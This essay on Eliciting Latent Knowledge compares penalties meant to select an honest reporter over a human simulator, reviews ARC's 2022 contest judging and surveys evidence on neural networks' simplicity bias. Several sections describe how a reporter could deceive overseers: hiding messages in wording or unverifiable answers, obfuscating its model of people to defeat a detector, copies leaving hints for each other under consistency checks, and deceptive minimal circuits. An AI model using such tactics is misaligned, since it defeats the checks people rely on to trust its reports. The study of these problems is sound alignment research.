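The breaker limits the bad reporter's computation by giving it an intermediate model, better than the human one but much smaller than the predictor. If the intermediate model disagrees with people about something observable, people are probably wrong. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the human net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N. If running a model takes one operation per node, then 1,000 runs of the intermediate model take 2,000N operations. A translator that reads one predictor node in a million needs 1,000,000N, or 500 times as many. To use fewer operations than those 1,000 runs, it would have to read fewer than one node in 500 million.

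This assumes that a model only twice the size of the human model can detect the errors that the builder's checks depend on. If the builder finds checks that depend on subtler errors, the bad reporter needs a larger model. With an intermediate model of size 1,000,000N, the same 1,000 runs take a billion N operations, as many as a translator needs to read one in every thousand of the predictor's nodes. The breaker's advantage therefore shrinks as people's mistakes become harder to detect.

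Complexity theory also gives some reason to expect consistency checks to be demanding. Suppose a questioner with limited computing power interviews much more powerful witnesses who may lie. The questioner can verify many more kinds of claim by interviewing two witnesses separately than by interviewing one. A lone witness can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two have to keep to a single story without knowing what the other has been asked. Christiano and colleagues compare a reporter to such witnesses, because it answers each input without knowing which of its other answers the builder will compare with that one. They call their own counterexample "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may well give direct translation a large advantage.

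Christiano and colleagues would also accept a penalty under which the honest reporter doesn't score best. The shortcut reporter looks for arguments that the diamond is really in the room as well as arguments that people will think so, which requires something like direct translation. If the builder knew all of a bad reporter's shortcuts, they could search for the translator that scores best when combined with those shortcuts, then use it without them. Since the builder won't know the shortcuts in advance, they suggest learning them with imitative generalisation. A person would try to do as well as possible under the penalty, using the learned information that helps most, and would later use the same information to answer honestly. They put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this at under 50%.

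### Combining length and time in a circuit

Length and time can favour different reporters, and a penalty on circuit size takes both into account. Because a circuit has no loops, turning a program into one means writing out every step. For a program that is ℓ bits long, including any stored data, and runs for t steps, the result is roughly

circuit size ≈ ℓ + t

apart from factors that grow slowly. A fast program therefore gives a small circuit unless it carries a huge table. A short but slow program gives an enormous one, although someone might find a smaller circuit that computes the same function.

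Two invented cases with the same human simulator show how the measures can give different results. In one, the translator needs a long dictionary because the predictor's concepts are alien, but each question uses only a few entries. In the other, the translator applies one short rule to a billion nodes, as when it searches every point in space for the diamond.

| Case | Reporter | Length (million bits) | Time (million steps) | Circuit size (millions) |
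|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien concepts | Direct translator | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Alien concepts | Human simulator | 11 | 50 | 61 |
| Many nodes | Direct translator | 2 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| Many nodes | Human simulator | 11 | 50 | 61 |

With alien concepts, the simulator is shorter, but the translator is faster and has the smaller circuit. With many nodes, all three results are reversed. In both cases the faster one has the smaller circuit only because the times differ by more than the lengths do. If the simulator's inference took half a million steps in the alien case, it would be shorter and faster and have the smaller circuit.

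### Can the smallest circuit be harmful?

Before working on ELK, Christiano had considered how circuit size bears on another kind of bad model. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a harmful inner optimiser. A daemon pursues its own goals and makes good predictions only because that helps it survive selection. When conditions change, it may instead make whatever predictions serve those goals.

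Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit would be safe. If a daemon uses complicated reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and always decides to, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well. The daemon must also contain a part that makes the predictions, and that part is smaller than the whole daemon.

The intuition is hard to prove. A natural proof would describe a procedure that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one without the daemon. But cryptographic scrambling could hide the daemon so well that no efficient procedure could separate it from the rest of the circuit. The smaller circuit might still exist, but the proof could not rely on finding it efficiently.

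The argument also doesn't carry over to the human simulator, because removing unnecessary parts from it would not leave a translator behind.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit could behave deceptively. His argument starts from a large collection of tasks, such as classifying images according to a given set of training examples. The circuit could store a finished classifier for each task, or contain a learning algorithm that produces a classifier from the examples. If each stored classifier takes 100,000 operations and the learning algorithm takes 5 million, the circuit with the learning algorithm is smaller when there are more than 50 tasks.

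Hubinger then assumes that the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average performance B on the whole collection works by searching for a good policy and then running it. He also assumes that on at least one task, the policy the circuit finds behaves deceptively.

The construction combines the tasks into one. The combined task begins by choosing one of the original tasks at random, and then proceeds exactly as that task would. For K tasks, a circuit π therefore has expected performance

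V(π) = (1/K) × (V₁(π) + V₂(π) + … + V_K(π))

This is the same average as before, so the same circuit is the smallest that reaches B on the combined task. That circuit is sometimes given the bad task, and then it finds and runs the deceptive policy. So under Hubinger's assumptions, there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

A fast circuit could find a deceptive policy even if Christiano's intuition is right that selection would remove a daemon's unnecessary reasoning. The circuit searches for a policy that works, and the fastest search won't necessarily find the fastest policy. It might find a simple one instead, and Hubinger thought the simplest solutions to hard tasks were likely to be deceptive. A builder would need a speed penalty that also makes the circuit penalise slow policies, which Hubinger left as an open problem.

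The result depends mostly on the assumptions. A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any property of deception, so it would work for any other behaviour. It also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit performs a search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then combining the tasks gives a single task with the same problem. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general, and said that the story about search was meant to make the assumptions believable.

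Another commenter doubted that story, because a circuit that had to learn a policy would seem slower than one with the policy already built in. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. For enough different functions, a general method such as gradient descent should take fewer resources than storing an answer for each. The example makes it believable that search is needed, but it does not show that the search would find a deceptive policy.

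Hubinger does not give a task whose smallest circuit is known to be deceptive. He still considers his counterexample quite natural, because it only requires an environment varied enough to involve learning how to learn. He also leaves open whether a penalty on computation could be part of a solution. Christiano had already written that the question about minimal circuits mattered little in itself, since almost all realistic learning procedures are also strongly biased toward simplicity. In neural networks, this bias comes partly from using the same weights in many places.

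### Counting time on a logarithmic scale

Leonid Levin combined length and time in a different way in the 1970s. The Levin complexity of an output x is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length(p) + log₂ time(p)]

over all programs p that produce x. The logarithm comes from the cost of searching for a program. Suppose a search runs every possible program side by side, and gives a program of ℓ bits a share of about 2^(−ℓ) of the total time. A program that needs t steps will finish after about 2^ℓ × t steps, and the logarithm of that is ℓ + log₂ t.

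Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, is based on a similar search. Under this prior, longer programs contribute less to the probability of their output, and a program's contribution roughly halves each time its running time doubles. Alignment researchers often use the name more loosely to mean any preference for fast models.

Running time hardly affects the score on a logarithmic scale unless the differences are enormous. In the case with alien concepts, running time adds 20 bits to the translator's score and 26 to the simulator's, but the simulator still wins because it is a million bits shorter. In the case with many nodes, the translator wins because it is 9 million bits shorter, even though it takes 20 times as long.

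Running time would matter if inference were exponentially hard. A simulator that had to try every combination of 2 million yes-or-no variables would take 2^(2 million) steps, which would add 2 million bits to its Levin complexity. The translator would then have the lower score, even in the case with alien concepts. But no reporter could run for that long in training, so among reporters that a builder could train, the shorter one will nearly always have the lower Levin complexity.

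A builder who wants the direct translator therefore needs to know a lot about the predictor and the training questions before choosing a penalty.

| Measure | The direct translator wins if | A bad reporter wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | its dictionary is shorter than a model of a person | the dictionary is longer, and the human simulator wins |
| Operations per answer | the training questions need costly human inference that the predictor has already done in its own terms | human inference is easy and translation involves many nodes, so the human simulator wins |
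| Operations, including the predictor's | the truth is predictable before people's beliefs are | people's beliefs are predictable first in some training cases, and the shortcut reporter wins |
| Operations, with consistency checks | a consistent false story requires many runs of the predictor | a much smaller model reveals people's errors, and a simulator that adjusts its answers wins |
| Circuit size | its length and operations together come to less | the human simulator's come to less, even if it is longer or slower |
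| Levin complexity | its dictionary is shorter, or human inference takes exponentially long | the human simulator is shorter and its inference is feasible |

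## Which pessimistic assumptions did the ELK contest judges accept?

A breaker who can assume enough about the predictor and the training questions can defeat every penalty in the original ELK report. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to decide how much a breaker may assume, because it was offering money for strategies that held up against counterexamples. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

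The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required an entry to survive every counterexample ARC had already published, so that the breaker "would need to specify something new about the test case" to defeat it. The entry did not have to solve the problem. For each entry, the judges therefore had to decide whether their counterexample used an assumption they had already granted. An entry won a prize if they could defeat it only by making what they called a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption". If a granted assumption, or a new one too slight to count, was enough to defeat it, the entry got an honourable mention at most. The awards therefore show which assumptions the judges found easy to accept and which they found harder to accept.

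### What the breaker could assume from the start

The announcement listed nine features of a hard case, which a breaker could assume all at once:

1. The AI's concepts may differ so much from ours that a direct translator needs an arbitrarily long description.
2. The human net is simpler than the predictor's, by as much as the breaker likes.
3. The predictor's net may be arbitrarily large, and a single human concept may depend on a fixed share of it, so translation may take arbitrarily much computation.
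4. The human simulator's inference is cheap, and the people questioning it cannot think of questions that would make it expensive.
5. A model can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true.
6. The predictor, though large, has a short description, shorter than that of the human net.
7. Some plans involve tampering that the predictor foresees and people do not notice.
8. Once the tampering has happened, there may be no later action that would reveal it.
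9. Undetectable tampering may have nothing recognisable in common with the detectable kind, and its early steps may be useless for detectable tampering.

The first four features come from the counterexamples to penalties on length and computation. The fifth comes from the counterexample to penalising reliance on late stages of the forecast, and the sixth from the counterexample to penalising reporters that work with many predictors. Under the last three, the builder cannot rely on further investigation or on practice with cruder tampering. Entrants could argue that some of the features were impossible or inconsistent with each other. ARC left one gap in the fourth feature because it could not rule out that an algorithm's designer would find a trick for generating hard questions.

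All nine features describe the predictor, the people or the world, and none concerns what training selects. That part of a counterexample came from separate advice that breakers should look for cases where "you get what you train for". If a builder trains with a loss L, the breaker describes a model that chooses its outputs to minimise L. The builder must then explain why training would not find that model, or why the method works even if it does.

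This meant that the builder could win a prize if the breaker's counterexample needed a new fact about the world, but not if it needed only a new bad reporter that did well under the builder's objective.

### Rewarding varied answers

One group of entries started from the fact that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. The builder could therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

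The breaker's reporter varies its answers at random. It works out how likely a person would consider each possible world, then picks one using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who sees a full pedestal would be 90% sure that the diamond is there. The reporter could answer "no" if some irrelevant digit in the predictor's state is 0 and "yes" otherwise, so its answers would vary without depending on whether the diamond is there.

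They may even vary more than honest ones. If a reporter says "no" a fraction p of the time, each answer carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For the random reporter p is 0.1, which gives 0.47 bits. If thieves have taken the diamond in 5% of such cases, the direct translator's answers carry only 0.29 bits. The labels do not expose the random reporter either, because the training data contain only questions that people can answer with confidence, and there it almost always gives their answer.

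The judges argued that where the human simulator is "much simpler and faster than the direct translator", the random reporter is too. The condition is about the world, and the listed features guarantee it. The inference is sound because reading a digit adds very little to a program that is already far shorter and faster. But concluding that training would produce the random reporter also requires assuming that training finds whatever scores well and is short and fast. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries received honourable mentions.

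### Looking for a model of a person

A human simulator must contain a model of a person, so other entrants tried to detect that model. For example, a builder could train a helper network to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalise the reporter if the helper succeeds. The helper might predict how sure people are, or what they would say when they are unsure. Predicting their answers to the training questions would not work, because an honest reporter gives those answers too.

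The breaker replies with an obfuscated simulator, which gives the same answers as the plain one but is so scrambled that the helper can't use it. The same counterexample defeated two proposals to penalise reporters that are easy to adapt to many predictors.

As an extreme illustration, the judges pointed to indistinguishability obfuscation, which cryptographers in 2022 widely thought possible. An obfuscator O of this kind rewrites a program without changing its output on any input. If C₀ and C₁ are programs of the same size that always give the same output, then for every efficient test D,

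|P(D accepts O(C₀)) − P(D accepts O(C₁))|

is negligibly small. In other words, nobody can tell which of the two programs someone scrambled.

Suppose the human simulator works out that a person would be 63% sure and then answers "yes", and that another program of the same size always gives the same answers without ever computing the 63%. After obfuscation, the helper can't tell the two programs apart, so it can recover the 63% from the first only if it could also recover it from the second. The judges wrote that nobody could adapt the obfuscated reporter to anything except by using it as a black box, which is more than the definition guarantees. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can turn every program into a black box, and the argument about the 63% works only if such a second program exists.

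### Is this kind of obfuscation still plausible?

Jain, Lin and Sahai proved that indistinguishability obfuscation exists if three problems are hard enough. The first is solving linear equations when random errors have corrupted some of the answers. The second is distinguishing random bits from the output of a generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. The third, called Decision Linear, concerns a kind of algebraic group that cryptographers usually build from elliptic curves. "Hard enough" means roughly that, for some ε > 0, an attacker who runs for 2^(n^ε) steps still fails, where n is the problem's size.

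The Exponential Time Hypothesis is not among these assumptions, so its refutation in October 2026 does not invalidate the theorem. The new 3-SAT algorithms also still take more than 2^(n^ε) steps for every fixed ε below 1, once n is large enough, so an equally large speed-up on the three problems would leave them hard enough for the theorem to apply.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company named the algorithms or disclosed its methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether Decision Linear is affected. The weaknesses do not affect the new American encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics.

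If Decision Linear turned out to be easy, this proof would no longer show that obfuscation is possible, but other ways to build an obfuscator have been proposed. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to resist quantum attack. One relies on NTRU, a problem about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and on a new assumption called Equivocal LWE. The possibility the judges mentioned in 2022 is therefore still plausible, though its best-known proof may have lost some support.

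The contest result depends very little on this, because the judges thought simpler obfuscation would defeat every concrete proposal in the group. Any particular helper network has a fixed size and training budget, so a reporter only has to hide its model of people from that helper.

A bigger weakness of the obfuscated simulator counterexample is that it depends on how much simpler human simulation is than direct translation. The judges wrote that if "human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation", an obfuscated simulator would be simpler and faster too. But scrambling adds complexity. If the simulator takes 11 million bits and the translator 12 million, a scramble that doubles the simulator's length makes it longer than the translator. The breaker can stipulate a bigger gap, since the announcement allows arbitrarily large ones, but someone with an actual predictor can't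 assume that its gap is big enough.

Even a short and fast obfuscated simulator might be hard for training to find. A cryptographer writes a plain program and then runs an obfuscator on it, whereas gradient descent has to reach the obfuscated program in small steps. Mild obfuscation could develop this way, because each change that makes the helper less accurate improves the reporter's score. It is much less clear that gradient descent could find cryptographic obfuscation, since a small change to such a program usually breaks it. The judges nevertheless gave these proposals at most an honourable mention. That fits the contest's rule, because the obfuscated simulator is a new reporter and requires no new assumptions about the SmartVault, the predictor or the people.

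### Making the answers useful to a second AI

More than half of the winning entries that ARC listed by name rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal activity. Honest answers would help it do this, but random answers would not help much if it had limited computing power, because it could not work backwards from them to the state that produced them.

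The breaker first proposed that a reporter could hide messages in its wording. If it can phrase each answer in eight ways, it can send 3 bits per answer, or 60 bits in 20 answers, without changing what any of them means. It can also send messages through its answers to questions whose answers people do not know. Suppose there are 100 such questions and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. Honest answers carry about 47 bits, while a reporter that ignores the truth can send 100. The judges considered these channels "essentially always available" and gave only honourable mentions to entries that left them open.

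Better entries limited how a reporter could send messages through its answers. Some stripped out the phrasing or allowed only a few possible answers, and some required the answers to be consistent with one another. A reporter then has to describe a single world that people would find plausible, and can send a message only through its choice of world. With four equally plausible worlds, it can send 2 bits. The judges conceded that with thousands of interconnected questions, there may be no computationally tractable way to find a plausible world that encodes the right message.

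The judges could still imagine worlds in which a reporter could easily send information through its answers. For example, nothing the camera shows depends on what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so a reporter could say anything about it. A builder could exclude irrelevant questions like this, but the video may also not show whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could then use its answer to that question to send information instead of telling the truth. The judges called this a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", and entries that forced the breaker to make it won prizes.

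The judges were right that the assumption concerns the world, since it says that there are loose details and that messages are easy to encode in them. But the counterexample also requires two networks to develop a shared code during training, and the judges did not count this as a further assumption. The objective rewards such a code because it can carry more information than the truth, but the networks might settle on honest descriptions first and never leave them.

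### Compressing the predictor's state

Two winning entries put a compressor between the predictor and the reporter. The compressor reduces the predictor's state to a short message that must contain enough information to answer a set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. Receiving only this message should make it harder for the reporter to infer what a person watching the video would believe.

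The breaker moves the human simulator into the compressor. The compressor computes how probable a person would find each possible set of answers, then gives a set with probability p a code of about −log₂ p bits. If the person would give the most likely set a probability of 1/2, its code is one bit long. This code is shorter than any message that would help an honest reporter, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. The message also contains no information about the video beyond what follows from the answers, and it reproduces all the person's mistakes.

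Here the judges doubted their own counterexample. The simplest version has to consider every possible set of answers, and 40 yes-or-no questions have about a trillion. They wrote that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". In some settings there are ways to approximate the best code with little computation, but the judges counted the existence of one here as a further pessimistic assumption. This assumption is again about the world, because it concerns how easily people's beliefs can be compressed.

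The judges also said that in practice they expected the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. They made a similar prediction about another winning idea, training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. Both strategies fail in the worst case because the reporter is sometimes dishonest, though the judges expected it to be partly honest.

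### How firm was the ranking?

Nobody won the contest's top prize of $50,000. In the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a commenter suggested that an AI undergoing consistency checks might leave hints for the other copies of itself that the builder was comparing it with. An ELK report author agreed that in the worst case this would defeat every proposal in the report, but said ARC would "definitely" have paid $50,000 for a proposal with no other known counterexample. The author called the choice of which counterexamples to deal with first "a complicated aesthetic judgment".

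| What the breaker adds to the listed features | Best result for the entry | Mainly a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator that picks plausible answers at random | Honourable mention | What training selects |
| An obfuscated simulator | Honourable mention | What training selects |
| Messages hidden in wording or in answers nobody can check | Honourable mention | What training selects |
| Messages hidden in the choice of a plausible world | Prize | The world |
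| A cheap way to compress what people believe | Prize | The world |
| Copies of an AI that leave hints for each other | $50,000 prize, never awarded | What training selects |

The judges did not accept the last row's assumption about training because it involves a system that searches for ways around its training, a problem they hoped to handle separately.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the largest award among the first 30 proposals, $20,000, went to Sam Marks for a strategy that required the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen a little faster at each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, but the human simulator suddenly changes its answer. To defeat this strategy, the breaker has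 to assume that the predictor stores its knowledge in a form where small changes matter a great deal, such as sentences whose meaning can be reversed by inserting "not".

Awards only roughly indicate which assumptions the judges accepted, though. The announcement also allowed prizes for promising or clarifying ideas, and according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find researchers whom the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might hire. ARC said it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it did not plan to correct.

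One of the fuzzy calls concerned entries that limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read. These entries fail if learning what people will believe sometimes requires reading less of the predictor than learning what is true. The fifth listed feature is almost the same assumption, but about time instead of the amount read. The judges found that the two counterexamples had identical structure but were not technically the same, and could not say whether the difference deserved a prize. They rarely had to settle this, because most of these entries contained other ideas that needed a more complicated counterexample.

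### What entrants objected to

One commenter under *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked whether any proposal could still succeed once everyone had agreed that the human simulator was simpler and faster. The commenter argued that any way of getting an honest reporter would then require more compute, and ARC rejects methods that require a lot more. The reply was that only the reporter would need the extra compute, not the predictor. If training the reporter takes 10% as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's share raises the total from 110% to 120% of the predictor's compute, an increase of about 9%. The reply addresses the objection about compute but doesn't dispute that the human simulator is simpler and faster.

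Another entrant proposed training the reporter against a series of evaluators, from one that was easy to fool up to the best that people could manage, and heavily punishing it for repeating a weak evaluator's mistakes. The breaker's counterexample was a reporter that imitates the best evaluator. The entrant asked how a reporter could learn to do that without seeing that evaluator's answers. Someone playing the breaker replied that one could simply say that this ability "happens to be easier for SGD to find" than direct translation. They imagined drawing reporters at random from a barrel and keeping the first that did perfectly in training, and said the builder had to show that training would not find the bad reporter.

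The respondent acknowledged that gradient descent does not work like this. The barrel also contains every banana reporter, so it gives a breaker no reason to take the imitator more seriously than those reporters. The entrant still accepted the ruling, saying, "It's your game, you get to make the rules".

In *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, an entrant writing as throwaway8238 complained that the rules never made clear what a builder could assume about the AI's architecture, and that without a stated architecture "we can always handwave away any" solution. The entrant reduced the problem to three bits: what people can see, whether the diamond is fake, and what the AI answers. No training data based only on the first bit can teach the AI to report the second. The entrant then argued that each winning strategy could succeed only by assuming something about the AI's inner workings.

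The three-bit argument shows that labels alone are not enough, which ARC had already said. In its announcement, ARC advised entrants to "open up the black box" and use a penalty that depends on the model's structure. But the complaint about architecture is fair. ARC described nine features of the world in some detail and said little about the network except that gradient descent trains it. When another commenter asked whether a strategy had to work for any architecture, the reply was roughly yes, although one that worked only for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, would be interesting. To argue for a transformer-only strategy, a builder would have needed evidence about which solutions transformers tend to learn.

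## What kinds of solution do trained networks prefer?

Researchers have some evidence of that kind, though most of it comes from networks far smaller than today's language models. The evidence bears on three premises behind the counterexamples: that training favours models with short descriptions, that it favours models that compute quickly, and that a model's concepts become harder to translate as its capability grows.

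### Counting the functions a network computes

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven bits and answer yes or no. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits records the function a network computes, and there are 2^128 possible functions. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how well its string compresses under a Lempel–Ziv method, related to the one used in zip files. A function that always answers "no" has a very low K.

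They began without any training. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function came out. If the network had no preference, each function would have a probability of about 3 in 10^39, and they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. In fact, simple functions kept turning up, and a function's probability fell roughly as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

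This has the same form as the simplicity prior in the arguments about ELK, with the compressed string in place of the shortest program. The exponent matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. This growth cancels the 2^(−K) fall in each function's probability, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any given complexity. If each function's probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 120 would together be 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as those of complexity 20.

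Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by an even larger factor. The researchers trained both kinds of network to make no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse and usually ended up with a function more complex than the target. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern.

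These results support the premise that training favours simple functions, but the complexities involved are on the order of a hundred bits, while the reporters in the ELK arguments may differ in length by a million. With a gap that large, the strength of the bias hardly matters. Even if a reporter's probability halved only once for every 10,000 extra bits, a million-bit advantage would multiply the odds by 2^100. The ELK arguments depend more on whether the shorter reporter is also simpler in the sense that networks favour.

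Lempel–Ziv compression works by finding repeated stretches, so it misses any pattern that takes a long calculation to produce, such as the binary digits of π. Some of the builder's hopes for a short dictionary depended on such calculations, like the simulation of random debris in the Game of Life. These experiments give no evidence that training would favour a reporter just because a short but very slow program could generate it.

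### Architecture or gradient descent?

Setting weights at random involves no training, so the preference it reveals must come from the architecture and the distribution of initial weights. Gradient descent could add another preference. To test this, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier study from the same research group, trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data, stopping each one when it first classified all the training examples correctly. Mingard and colleagues estimated each function's probability under training from how often it appeared, then compared this with its probability among randomly set weights that fit the data. They report that the two probabilities agree to a first approximation across many data sets and architectures.

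This suggests that training is more like a random draw than a search for the lowest penalty, so a breaker can reasonably add up the probabilities of all the banana reporters.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, applied a similar idea to larger networks. Starting from a trained network's weights, they move in a random direction until the network's predictions change noticeably, and record the distance. From many such distances, they estimate the probability that random initial weights would fall in the surrounding region where the network behaves almost the same. The negative logarithm of that probability is a description length, since a region with probability 2^(−K) takes K bits to specify.

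For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the chance is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per parameter, which is more than it would take to store each parameter as an ordinary 32-bit number. Either the method badly underestimates the region's size or the distribution of initial weights is a poor code for trained ones. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the truth, so comparisons between similar networks are more informative than any single estimate.

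Scherlis and Belrose made one such comparison with networks rather like the banana reporter. They trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, and rewarded one for making mistakes on held-out images. For much of training, the sabotaged network occupied the larger region. After about 30,000 steps, as its errors on the held-out images grew, its region became the smaller one, which means its description was longer. The difference appeared even when they measured the networks on training images that both classified equally well. This supports the decision to set aside reporters that, for no particular reason, go wrong outside the training data. An experimenter who had both a human simulator and a direct translator could measure them the same way, using only easy questions.

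Scherlis and Belrose favour the volume hypothesis, the idea that the architecture makes simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights, and that gradient descent reaches each region of low loss with probability roughly proportional to its size. They think the strictest version is probably false for real networks. They also cite experiments by Chiang and colleagues, who repeatedly set a network's weights at random until it fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalised much like trained ones, but the method was too slow for all but very simple tasks.

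The choice of optimiser also matters. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analyses transformers trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of gradient descent that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. It concludes that this variant learns the different patterns in the data at more even rates, which gives it a weaker simplicity bias than ordinary gradient descent and helps the transformers generalise. Scherlis and Belrose suggest almost the opposite, because on their account the variant seeks out large regions, which is where the simple functions are.

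Both accounts may be right, because one is about the order in which a network learns patterns and the other is about how much of parameter space a solution occupies. But a breaker who says that training favours "the simpler reporter" could mean either, and with this optimiser the two meanings may refer to different reporters.

### What transformers find easy

Wilson contrasts restriction biases, which rule solutions out, with soft biases, which only make some solutions more likely. A convolutional network is designed to respond in the same way wherever an object appears in a picture. A transformer isn't designed to do this, but after training it can respond more consistently across positions than a convolutional network does. So a builder can't always tell from a network's design which regularities it will learn.

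Small changes in design can also strongly affect which solution a network learns. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced two fixed mathematical functions in a transformer like GPT-2, the one that each unit applies to its input and the one that turns attention scores into weights. They learned the replacements from held-out data for one task, froze them, and retrained the network from scratch. The altered transformers learned to add four-digit numbers and to solve short nested calculations modulo 7 two to three times as fast as the standard one. On the nested calculations, both versions fitted the training examples perfectly, but the standard transformer still made mistakes on new ones, which the altered version largely avoided. Both had the same number of layers and the same data, so the difference came from the replaced functions.

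The replacements rarely helped on tasks other than the one they came from, and often made the network worse than a standard transformer. On ordinary text the gains were small but carried over between data sets. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit natural language better than code and are poorly equipped for algorithmic tasks.

That might favour the human simulator. Much of what it has to learn is how people think and talk, whereas a direct translator might have to do something like search the predictor's position nodes. A transformer could then learn the simulator more easily even if the translator had the shorter description. This is only an analogy, since the algorithmic tasks were small puzzles and a translator that reads a few well-placed activations would be nothing like them.

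A short rule can also be very hard to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with simpler networks on parity problems, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain hidden bits are 1. If the rule involves 3 bits out of 20, there are 1,140 ways to choose them, so specifying the rule takes only about 10 bits of information. But a network that has found two of the three relevant bits can still only guess the answer. It does no better than a network that has found none, so gradient descent gets little signal to guide it. The study builds on another from 2026, which found that transformers are so strongly biased towards simplicity that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data sets.

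Language models do not always find a short rule when one exists. Nikankin and colleagues found that they do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules of thumb, although a single short algorithm would work. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) cites this work as evidence against a built-in simplicity bias, and cites several other studies that support one. It proposes adding description length to the training objective.

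Some of a transformer's preferences come from its data. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on tasks at several levels of complexity and then gave them new examples in the prompt. The transformers consistently settled on the simplest hypothesis that could explain the examples, although a more complex one also fitted. The builder's reporter starts from a predictor already trained on a lot of data, so it may inherit preferences that a freshly initialised network would not have.

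### How the amount of data changes the winner

The arguments about ELK usually treat the strength of the simplicity bias as fixed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that it depends on how much data there is. They model a network as choosing the solution p that minimises

length(p) + N × excess(p)

where N is the number of training examples and excess(p) is the average number of extra bits it takes to record a label because p predicts the labels imperfectly. With few examples the length dominates, and with many the errors do.

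Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was above or below five. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue, while shape was reliable but took longer to describe. Every picture also carried a small watermark, which largely revealed the answer to a network that had memorised enough different patterns. They report that as the amount of training data increased, the networks moved from one clue to the next in the order their formula predicts. More data first made the networks more reliable, because learning the shape became worthwhile. Beyond a certain point, more data could make them less reliable, because memorising the watermarks became worthwhile too.

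The human simulator can have the same role as the watermark. Suppose the direct translator is a million bits shorter, as in the earlier invented example with five layers, but labellers occasionally make confident mistakes. The simulator predicts those mistakes, while the translator can only treat them as random errors. If a fraction p of the labels are wrong, the translator's excess is H(p) bits per question, the same quantity that measured how much the random reporter's answers vary.

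| Labels that are wrong | Extra bits per question | Questions needed before the simulator wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | It never wins |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 680 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 12 million |

So even if the translator is the shorter reporter, a builder who collects more labels of the same quality could end up with a different one. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, which is fair for an argument in principle, but in practice those errors may determine which reporter training selects.

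A guarantee that Wilson discusses does not settle which reporter wins. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

for a model that takes K bits to describe and has n training examples. A reporter of a million bits that makes no mistakes on 100 million questions will therefore, with 95% confidence, be wrong on less than 6% of new ones. But the new questions have to come from the same source as the old ones. A human simulator of the same length gets the same guarantee, and neither guarantee covers a theft behind a hacked camera.

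### Is there a preference for speed?

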